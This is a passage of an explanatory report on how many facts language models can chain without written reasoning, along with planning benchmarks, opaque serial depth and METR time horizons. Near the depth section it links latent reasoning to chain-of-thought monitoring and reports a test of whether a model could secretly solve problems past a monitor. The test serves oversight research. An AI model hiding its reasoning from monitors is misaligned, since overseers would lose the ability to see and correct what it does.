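|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71 (depth 4) | 52 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75 (depth 4) | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 (depth 8) | 54 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best. It scored between 83% and 87% up to depth 16, then dropped to 59% at depth 32. On yes/no questions at depths 16 and 32, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time, so they did no better than guessing.

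Breadth mattered most for counting, because the model has to find every paper in a group. As the groups grew from 100 to 250 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash's counting accuracy fell from 79% to 25%. Four of the eight models never got a count right.

Length had a smaller effect. When it increased from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 model, stayed at around 40%. Neither change was statistically significant, but each setting had at most 100 questions, so the test could easily have missed a real decline.

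One follow-up experiment suggests that some models stop searching too soon. GPT-5.6 Luna and the smallest Qwen3.5 model got 68% and 72% right when they had to choose the reachable paper from four. Tran and Saparov then added a fifth option, that none of the papers was reachable. This option was always wrong, but the two models' accuracy fell to 14% and 15%, and they wrote about half as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash still got 97% right. A researcher who used only the four-option version would have greatly overestimated how reliably the two weaker models could search.

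These results don't measure depth within one forward pass, because the models could write out their search. They also don't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6.1. The task would be much easier for a model that could run code. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models solved graph problems almost perfectly by calling existing software libraries. In *GraphWalk* (2026), models that could explore a maze with tools solved mazes that models couldn't solve from a description in the prompt.

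### When a model can search the web

A search agent is a model that writes queries, reads the results and decides what to look up next. For the Radiohead question, it might search for the band's singer, read "Thom Yorke", and then search for his birthday. The second query contains the result of the first hop, so the model doesn't have to hold the bridge entity inside the network while it finds the next fact. A ten-hop question could therefore need only one hop per forward pass.

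Deciding where to look remains difficult, and *Hi-Q* (2026) gives an idea of how much it matters. It tested two search procedures on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, with the same search system and the same model reading the results. A standard multi-step procedure gave exactly the right answer to 27.3% of the questions. A procedure that split a question into smaller ones whenever the passages it found weren't enough got 47.9%. Because the model was the same, its capacity for latent reasoning can't explain the difference.

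BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Such a question might ask for a novelist who trained as a vet, published a first book before 1960, and set it in a town whose bridge later collapsed. No single clue narrows the search much, so an agent may have to try hundreds of candidates.

OpenAI's original results show that web access alone wasn't enough. GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, while Deep Research, an agent trained to search persistently, scored 51.5%. The reasoning model o1 reached 9.9% without browsing, probably by working from facts it already knew. These early scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform, but the test clearly rewards good search strategy and persistence. The number of clues in a question is a poor measure of its depth, because an agent can check clues about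 the same novelist, for example, in any order.

### Checks for a multi-hop test

Before treating a score as evidence of multi-hop reasoning, researchers can run three checks on the test.

**One test is to remove each document in turn.** If a model still finds Thom Yorke's birthday without the Radiohead article, it didn't need that article to identify him. With more than two documents, removing them one at a time isn't enough, because a model might combine two and skip the others. Trivedi and colleagues' 2020 check covers every way of splitting the needed facts into two groups, so a question with four facts has seven splits.

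MuSiQue includes a stricter version that pairs each question with a copy whose documents lack a needed fact. A model gets credit only if it can tell which copy is answerable. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on these pairs.

Asking the sub-questions separately can help identify shortcuts. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) found that leading models often answered a HotpotQA question correctly but failed many of its sub-questions. For example, answering "When was Radiohead's singer born?" in two steps requires identifying the singer as Thom Yorke and finding his date of birth. A model that answers the full question and gives Yorke's date of birth correctly, but can't identify Radiohead's singer, has probably taken a shortcut. If it gets both sub-questions right and the full question wrong, the difficulty is more likely to be in connecting them.

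**Removing all the documents** shows how much a model can answer from memory. Researchers need to repeat this test for each new model. In 2021, a model given only the question scored just 4.6 F1 on MuSiQue, but newer models may know many more of the answers. Using documents written after a model's training, as Tran and Saparov did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an earlier draft may have been online.

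A question can pass all three checks and still be shallow. Comparing two birth dates, for example, requires both documents, but neither lookup depends on the other. To measure depth, researchers therefore also have to record which steps depend on which, and report scores by the length of the longest chain of dependent steps rather than by the number of documents.

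## How many facts can a model chain without writing its steps?

In tests that forbid written reasoning, the best models of late 2025 could often chain two facts from memory, sometimes three, but almost never four. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to manage four or five facts on a handful of questions. These numbers depend heavily on which facts the questions use and how well the test blocks shortcuts.

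Testers forbid the model from writing its steps so that the whole chain has to happen inside the network. If someone asks who married the performer of "Imagine", a model that has to answer immediately can't write down "John Lennon" before it recalls his wife.

A correct immediate answer doesn't prove that the model chained the facts without writing its steps. Its training data may include so many articles that mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono that it links them directly. It may guess a common answer, such as "United States" for a question about a country. Or it may write out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer immediately. Some commercial models don't let users turn reasoning off, so testers write the start of the answer for them, cap its length, and reject any response that includes reasoning.

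A wrong answer can also mislead about how many facts a model can chain. The model may not have learned one of the facts, or it may do badly because its training never required it to answer hard questions without writing out its reasoning first.

### Facts that did not meet in training

SOCRATES, a set of two-hop questions about real facts, excludes questions that a model could guess. To limit memorized answers, it also excludes questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born is meant to identify the year as 1984 first, but it could skip that step because many texts mention Johansson and the United States together.

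On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts in 80% of the chains when the hidden link was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of chain have two hops, so a single figure can't describe a model's two-hop ability. One possible reason is that a country's name is closely tied to facts such as its capital and language, whereas a year is loosely tied to thousands of unrelated events.

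The models' internal states also contained a recognizable trace of the hidden link more often on the kinds of question they answered more accurately. This suggests that the models reached many of the right answers by first identifying the country. But nobody can search all the text that a large model trained on, so the filter may have missed some memorized answers.

### Invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by making up the facts. They invented 693 couples and gave one partner in each a birthplace, as in "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four models on these facts, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, with 30 rewordings of each question and answer. For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the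 models could learn to combine the facts. The two-hop questions about the other 243 couples were kept for testing.

The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without writing out the steps, all four models did no better than chance. The two open models assigned the right city no higher probability than a city taken from another test question.

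Storing the facts in the wrong order doesn't seem to be the only problem. It seemed to be why Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer transformer failed, since the model had stored the second fact in too early a layer to use it. But if order were the only problem, and facts were scattered at random across the layers, about half the chains would work by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into the middle ones, and it still failed. They suspect that the model learns "Hay" as something to output, in a form that doesn't work as the starting point for another lookup.

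The result changed when one of the two facts was real. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, for example, then asked it who created that person's favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model got about 20% of the two-hop questions right without writing out its steps. It knew the real-world fact only about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in very roughly three out of ten cases where it could have. No text from before the experiment linked these fictional people to the answers, so this is strong evidence that even a small model can do two hops internally.

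The same model also had some success when both invented facts were in one training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated pairs. Its failure with separately learned facts is therefore weak evidence about what transformers can't do. That failure may partly reflect too little training on two-hop questions, since the small models that Yao and colleagues trained needed about 20,000 different ones, and these models were trained on 450.

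### Two hops, three hops and four

A later test returned to real facts but chained unrelated ones. One question asks which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but an article is unlikely to mention both facts. A three-hop question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death.

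Each question template has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one scores under 5%. The facts themselves weren't the obstacle, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7% of the single steps right and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Without writing, the scores in percent were much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
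| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance.

That drop is steeper than independent mistakes would produce. If Gemini got each hop right with the same probability, 60% on two hops would mean about 77% per hop, which predicts 46% on three hops and 36% on four. The actual scores were 34% and roughly zero. They seem more consistent with a model that has too few layers to complete the longer chains, although the longer questions also use somewhat different facts.

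The Gemini scores are also uncertain because Gemini 3 Pro was one of the models whose reasoning can't be switched off. The test counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong and capped answers at 20 tokens, but the service could conceivably have hidden some reasoning. The test's designer put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. The choice of facts also affected the results, with better-known facts raising Opus 4's two-hop score from 31% to 52% and lowering Gemini's from 60% to 53%.

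Adding **filler tokens**, which have no useful content, after the question raised both models' scores. The filler here was the numbers from 1 to 300. Gemini rose from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two hops but only from 5% to 7% on three. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The scores in the table for these two models include the filler.

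The text of the filler can't record intermediate results, because the numbers are the same for every question. The filler gives the model 300 more positions at which to compute, but in a standard transformer these add computation in parallel and leave the longest possible chain of sequential steps almost unchanged. The model may be using the extra positions to search for the same fact in several places at once. If so, multi-hop scores are partly limited by something other than depth.

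In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that by 2026 models would still be unable, without writing out any steps, to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this right in all 128 attempts. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the depth is only two: the lookups, then the addition. Questions that need an extra dependent step show more directly how depth lowers accuracy.

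On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models instead had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Both models can easily name an element from its atomic number, but here they had to work out the sum first.

Opus 4.5 did far better in a variant where it didn't have to recall facts, because the prompt included a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners, and the model only had to match entries. When the problem and tables were repeated several times, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and over 75% of the four-hop ones. The network therefore has enough layers for chains of this length. Its main difficulty is recalling a fact from its parameters when it has only just worked out which fact it needs.

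### From hops to minutes

Few real tasks require a model to combine facts such as state flowers and Pushkin's age. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended Ryan Greenblatt's research on reasoning without written steps to 43 benchmarks, including math, coding, general knowledge and tool use. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, and reported each model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time.

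They first established how long each question takes a person with pen, paper and a calculator. Some benchmarks came with recorded times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. They then made each model answer without reasoning and fitted a logistic curve to its success rate, which one can write as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp( b · (log t − log h) ))

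Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, b is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as that time increases, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half.

GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes. Horizons had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. That is about half the pace estimated earlier for software tasks with written reasoning. The researchers also measured difficulty without human times, by counting the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to solve each question. GPT-5.5's horizon by that measure was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days. The trend also held when they kept only questions with measured human times, so it doesn't depend on Claude's estimates.

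Three minutes of a person's time doesn't correspond to a fixed number of steps. A person might spend it adding a column of figures that a network can add in pairs, or trying to remember something that a network recalls instantly. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their benchmarks reward recall and that the horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning. They also consider it a lower bound, because reasoning models may not be used to answering immediately.

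The research also estimated that, across 35 models with public weights, the horizon roughly doubled with 4.2 times as many parameters, or with 1.3 times as many layers. If the figure for layers is right, going from 60 layers to 78 would double the horizon. But larger models usually also have more layers and more training, so these aren't separate effects. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay by one of the researchers, warns that the experiment had several confounders and that the team wasn't very confident in the figure for layers.

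### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a far longer horizon. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on competition math without written reasoning and put its horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ward and colleagues' trend, if extended, would give about 25 minutes in 2030, although their mix of tasks was much broader. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

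Subramani suspected the same thing and wrote 24 prompts, mostly multi-hop questions. He told Astra and Sol to give the answer as their first token, checked that OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens, and ran each prompt at least 20 times. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The most useful prompts are four versions of one question, each of which starts further back. The shortest starts from Belgrade's airport, which bears an inventor's name. The model has to identify him, count the letters in his surname, and give the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly:

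| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 3 | 100 | 30 |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Subramani concludes that Astra can handle about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can handle two or three. Both models failed completely on a cipher that they had to work out from an example.

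Guessing could account for Astra's 20% on the longest version. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so a model could narrow the answer to about seven elements without identifying the surname. Four right answers in 20 attempts is close to what guessing among those elements would give. The 62% and 70% are far above that. Still, running one question 50 times shows how reliably the model answers that question, but little about how it would do on others.

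One broader test uses generated arithmetic. The prompt sets four variables to small numbers and then changes them repeatedly, with instructions such as "b = b − d", and the model has to give a final value immediately. Astra followed chains about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. Part of this lead came from Astra predicting the results of some long, simple chains statistically, without doing every step. New versions of the test used swaps, or operations that can produce any value, to make the result harder to guess. All the models did worse on these, but Astra's chains were still about three times as long as the other models'.

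Astra's lead is therefore fairly well supported, but there is less evidence for what causes it. Subramani suggests that the cause is looping. A looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, and it carries much more information from one loop to the next than a written token could hold. This fits Kohli and colleagues' finding that a block of layers run twice could chain facts that an ordinary transformer could not.

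OpenAI has disclosed much less. The system card says Astra was trained with filtered data and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention looping. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company would share more details of the architecture later, according to Fortune (2026). He also said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Raschka points out that this could also describe a model with twice as many ordinary layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses at three or four loops, based on press reports and Pachocki's statement about depth.

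Even if Astra does loop, it may be better at these questions because of its size or training data. Raschka thinks better training recipes and data probably explain most of its overall improvement. To isolate the effect of looping, someone would have to train two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without, and give both the same questions.

### Does opaque serial depth predict the scores?

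Opaque serial depth is a formal counterpart to the depth that Pachocki compared with GPT-4's. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure it by counting the elementary operations on the longest path, each with at most two inputs. For example, a unit that multiplies each of four inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple function has a depth of four. The multiplications happen in parallel and count as one step, the addition takes two steps because pairs can be added at the same time, and the function takes one.

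The same result may be reachable by a shorter route, just as pointer doubling shortens a chain of links. The formal definition therefore takes the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function:

depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C)

Finding that minimum depth is generally intractable, so researchers calculate the depth of a known circuit and use that as an upper bound.

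Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has a version with more specific rules about what counts as readable. The model must have started out by learning to predict human text, and its written tokens must keep coming from that vocabulary. A model that feeds its internal state back to itself in place of words gets no credit for a readable step. For a standard transformer, the calculation comes down to approximately

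depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where the width is the number of values the model keeps for each token, the length is the number of tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60, and doubling the width adds 240. Running the whole stack twice doubles the depth to 10,320.

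A model can have a depth in the thousands and still get stuck after three hops, because depth here is measured in operations as small as adding two numbers. Recalling a single fact can take several layers' worth of them.

Depth appears to matter. If each doubling of the horizon takes 1.3 times as many layers, twice the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. A model within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth could therefore still be much more capable. The gap between Astra and Sol could be even larger, since their depths would differ fourfold if one had twice GPT-4's depth and the other had half. By the same estimate, extending the horizon from 3.6 minutes to 30.9 would take only about 2.3 times as many layers. That calculation is very rough, since it treats loops like extra layers and applies a trend from mixed tasks to competition math.

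However, depth is a poor predictor of any particular score. The same models did sixteen times better on SOCRATES when the hidden link was a country than when it was a year. Filler tokens nearly doubled Gemini's three-hop score but barely changed the depth that the formula gives. Opus 4.5 followed three links perfectly when they were in the prompt, but had a lot of trouble chaining facts from memory with the same layers.

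The figure can also be misleading about an architecture. Redwood Research calculates an unusually high depth for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which it attributes to long sequences of very small operations that contribute little computation. It considers this a flaw in its own definition of depth.

A figure for one token can also be too low, because in some looped designs an early loop on one token can read what a late loop computed for the previous token. The unwritten chain can then get longer with every token, even if each token gets only a few loops. In his statement, Pachocki doesn't specify whether OpenAI's figure covers one token or a whole answer.

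Developers who monitor chains of thought therefore need to calculate a model's depth and also test what it can do without writing its steps. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could not secretly solve math problems that normally took it at least 1,000 tokens, because a monitor with access to its full output caught it every time.

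## What do planning puzzles and long tasks measure?

A model can fail a long task because it never finds a way to the goal, or because it knows what to do but makes a mistake while doing it. Finding a way often takes search: trying out possible steps and looking ahead to where they lead. Following a known procedure takes no search, but one mistake in a thousand steps can ruin the result. Most scores on long tasks reflect both abilities without separating them, and a task can demand a lot of either without requiring much reasoning depth.

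Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the two abilities planning and execution. For someone booking a flight, planning means deciding what to compare and in what order, and execution means looking up the times and baggage rules for every flight without mixing them up. Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning.

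### Three blocks on a table

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle. Blocks stand on a table in stacks, and a robot hand can move one block at a time, as long as nothing is on top of it. Here is a small example:

```
Start:   C          Goal:   A
         A   B              B
                            C
```

The goal has two parts, A on B and B on C, and working on either one without considering the other creates extra moves. If the hand moves C off A and puts A on B, it has to take A off again before it can move B. If it starts by putting B on C, A is stuck at the bottom of the stack. The shortest plan is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Picking up a block and putting it down are separate actions, so the plan has six actions. Finding it requires some looking ahead, even with only three blocks.

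PlanBench, a set of planning tests by Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, made Blocksworld a standard test for language models. It also has a version with the names changed, in which picking up a block becomes "attack", for example. Other researchers use random strings, so that "unstack C from A" might become "xq7 p4 k2". The prompt still explains what each action does, and the puzzle has the same solutions. A conventional planning program does equally well on all these versions because it ignores what the names mean.

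Early language models did badly on the ordinary puzzles and solved almost none of the renamed ones. Many researchers concluded that the models couldn't plan and were instead matching patterns from texts about stacking blocks. A drop in scores on the renamed puzzles shows that a model uses the names, but a model can do that and still plan. People also find rules harder to follow when the names mean nothing. Complete failure on the renamed version is stronger evidence against planning.

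### Planning scores since 2025

Newer models do much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on eight kinds of puzzle from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks of each kind. The tasks were far larger than those in PlanBench, where Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. The models could write out their reasoning but couldn't use tools, and a program checked every plan.

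The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved:

| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Corrêa and colleagues ran three planning programs, each with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The best was Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than Scorpion Maidu when the puzzles used ordinary names, and came within three tasks of it when the names were random. The old conclusion that language models can't plan no longer holds for these puzzles.

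Gemini 3.1 Pro may have recognized the puzzles despite the random names. Its written reasoning shows that it often did for four of the eight kinds, including Blocksworld, and never for the other four. But with random names it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 for the kinds it often recognized and from 141 to 134 for the kinds it never did. If its success depended mostly on recognition, the drop should have been larger in the second group. Random names did make the model write much more, and it sometimes hit its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

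These scores don't show how much search the models did. Any valid plan counted, however long, and some of the puzzles have a simple procedure that always works. In Blocksworld, you can put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did. This moves each block at most twice and never requires looking ahead, so a 477-block puzzle mainly tests whether the model can keep track of the blocks.

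The same is true of Miconic, in which an elevator has to take passengers to their floors. Taking them one at a time always works, and all three planning programs solved all 45 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 and probably failed the other nine because of their length, since there is hardly anything to plan.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse but can't pull them, so a player who doesn't look ahead can get a box permanently stuck in a corner. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of these tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Requiring the shortest plan would also make search harder to avoid, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage at finding shortest plans.

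### Ten disks, 1,023 moves

The confusion between planning and execution caused a public dispute in June 2025, mostly about the Tower of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

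M(n) = 2 · M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves for the first four sizes, and 2^n − 1 moves for n disks. Ten disks take 1,023 moves.

Almost none of those moves require any thought. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg, always in the same direction around the three. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Once the player has picked the right direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even, no move requires any search.

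The puzzle isn't deep either, because you can work out any move without knowing the earlier ones. To find which disk moves on move 500, you halve the move number until it is odd and count the halvings. For 500 this takes two (250, then 125), so the third-smallest disk moves. The move number also determines which peg the disk goes to. A network could in principle work out all 1,023 moves in parallel. A model that derives each move from the current position creates a long chain that the puzzle doesn't require.

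In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested language models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, which involved checkers, blocks and river crossings. They made each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and compared reasoning models with similar models that don't write a long chain of thought (for example, DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3).

On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds of model on large ones. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning only delays the collapse and that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limitations.

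Several people objected. One reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was mostly the work of Claude Opus, as its human author acknowledges. It argues that the experiment mistook a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning, because a model that knows how to solve the puzzle still has to write out every move. If each move takes ten tokens, ten disks take about 10,000 tokens and 15 disks take about 330,000. A model limited to 64,000 tokens couldn't write out a solution for more than 12 disks. This is a good objection to the results for the tallest towers, but the token limit can't explain a failure at ten disks unless the model used most of its tokens for reasoning.

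The reply also points out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river crossing puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their guard have to cross in a small boat, and nobody may be with another pair's guard unless their own guard is there too. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three people. A model that answers that the puzzle is impossible is right, but a scoring program that expects a list of moves marks it wrong.

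Finally, the reply argues that solution length is a poor measure of a puzzle's difficulty. A river crossing can take far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi but need much more search. One remedy is to accept a program that prints the moves, which for the Tower of Hanoi takes a few lines for any number of disks. That would test whether a model can produce the procedure, but not whether it can carry out the moves.

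### How small errors add up

Sinha and colleagues explain Apple's result as a failure of execution. The models started correctly and kept going for many moves, so they seemed to know the plan. A longer puzzle gave them more chances to make a mistake.

Some arithmetic makes this plausible. As with multi-hop questions, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to s is

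H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is right 99% of the time on each step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. The difference in accuracy would be hard to notice on a test with one step per question, but it lets the model handle tasks ten times as long.

Here is what the formula predicts for the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
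|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi falls from 77% with 8 disks to 2% with 12. The model is equally reliable on every move, but success plotted against the number of disks seems to collapse suddenly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

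The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. If a model with 99% accuracy on each step caught and fixed half its mistakes, it would have a 50% chance of completing 138 steps instead of 69. But if one mistake made the next more likely, the model would do worse than the formula predicts.

Later models have written out solutions longer than the one for ten disks. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, the longest valid plan that GPT-5 found had 1,729 steps. It was for a Miconic task rather than Tower of Hanoi, but it shows that a language model can write more than a thousand steps in a row without an invalid one.

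### Models that see their own mistakes

To test execution on its own, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model got one word and had to add its number to a running total. If "stone" is 14 and "cloud" is −6, for example, the total goes from 0 to 14 to 8.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but their totals soon went wrong. When answering without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns with no mistakes. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge.

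Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't just due to wrong totals carrying forward.

They suspected that models make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes, so they rewrote the conversation history. When they filled it with correct answers, several models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they put in, the further accuracy at turn 100 dropped, even for larger models. One likely reason is that these models learned to continue text in the way it has gone so far, so wrong sums in the history make another wrong sum more likely.

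For models like these, the independence assumption is too optimistic. But Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why. Removing old turns helped ordinary models, but this only works if the task doesn't need the older information. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, because the checks contained mistakes too and used up the available context.

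Something similar may happen in less artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled this pattern. They acknowledge that whether a step was correct is often a matter of opinion.

They also asked models to add many numbers in a single turn. Without written reasoning, none of the ordinary models could reliably add more than six, including one with about a trillion parameters. With reasoning, the number of additions that each model got right at least 80% of the time varied enormously:

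| Model | Additions in one turn | Accuracy per step implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 managed 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the formula's assumptions, a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would be enough to explain that. These are 2025 models, but the large effect of small accuracy gaps on long tasks probably matters more than the scores.

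Even 2,176 additions are not a deep task, because a network could add the numbers in pairs and finish in 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues accept that a future model could learn to do the sum in parallel, so they also tested multiplication of 2×2 matrices, grids of four numbers for which the order of multiplication matters. Without written reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two. But a network can also combine matrices in pairs, as it can with swaps. Failing at two matrices is better evidence that the models struggle to do a dozen small calculations in one pass than that they struggle to follow a long chain.

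### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people, because real projects don't come with a list of steps to count. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. As in Ward and colleagues' study, a model's time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. Models can reason in writing and use tools in METR's tests, so their horizons are much longer than the few minutes that GPT-5.5 managed when it had to answer immediately.

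The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p. In a note on its modeling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula as

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

The 80% horizon is easy to misread because the curve has only two adjustable numbers and can't fit short and long tasks separately. METR (2026) notes that a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on short tasks, because its new successes flatten the whole curve.

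By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. METR (2026) had introduced a larger set in January and used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated soon afterwards at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours at least once. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because few tasks were that long and the human completion times for many of those were guesses.

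In results METR published on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and on more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, describes horizons on the earlier plot as doubling every four months and some capabilities as still improving exponentially. At that rate, horizons become eight times as long in a year, compared with a bit more than three times as long at the seven-month doubling time METR estimated in March 2025.

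Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment, two of which Newsroom America describes. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations clearly useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

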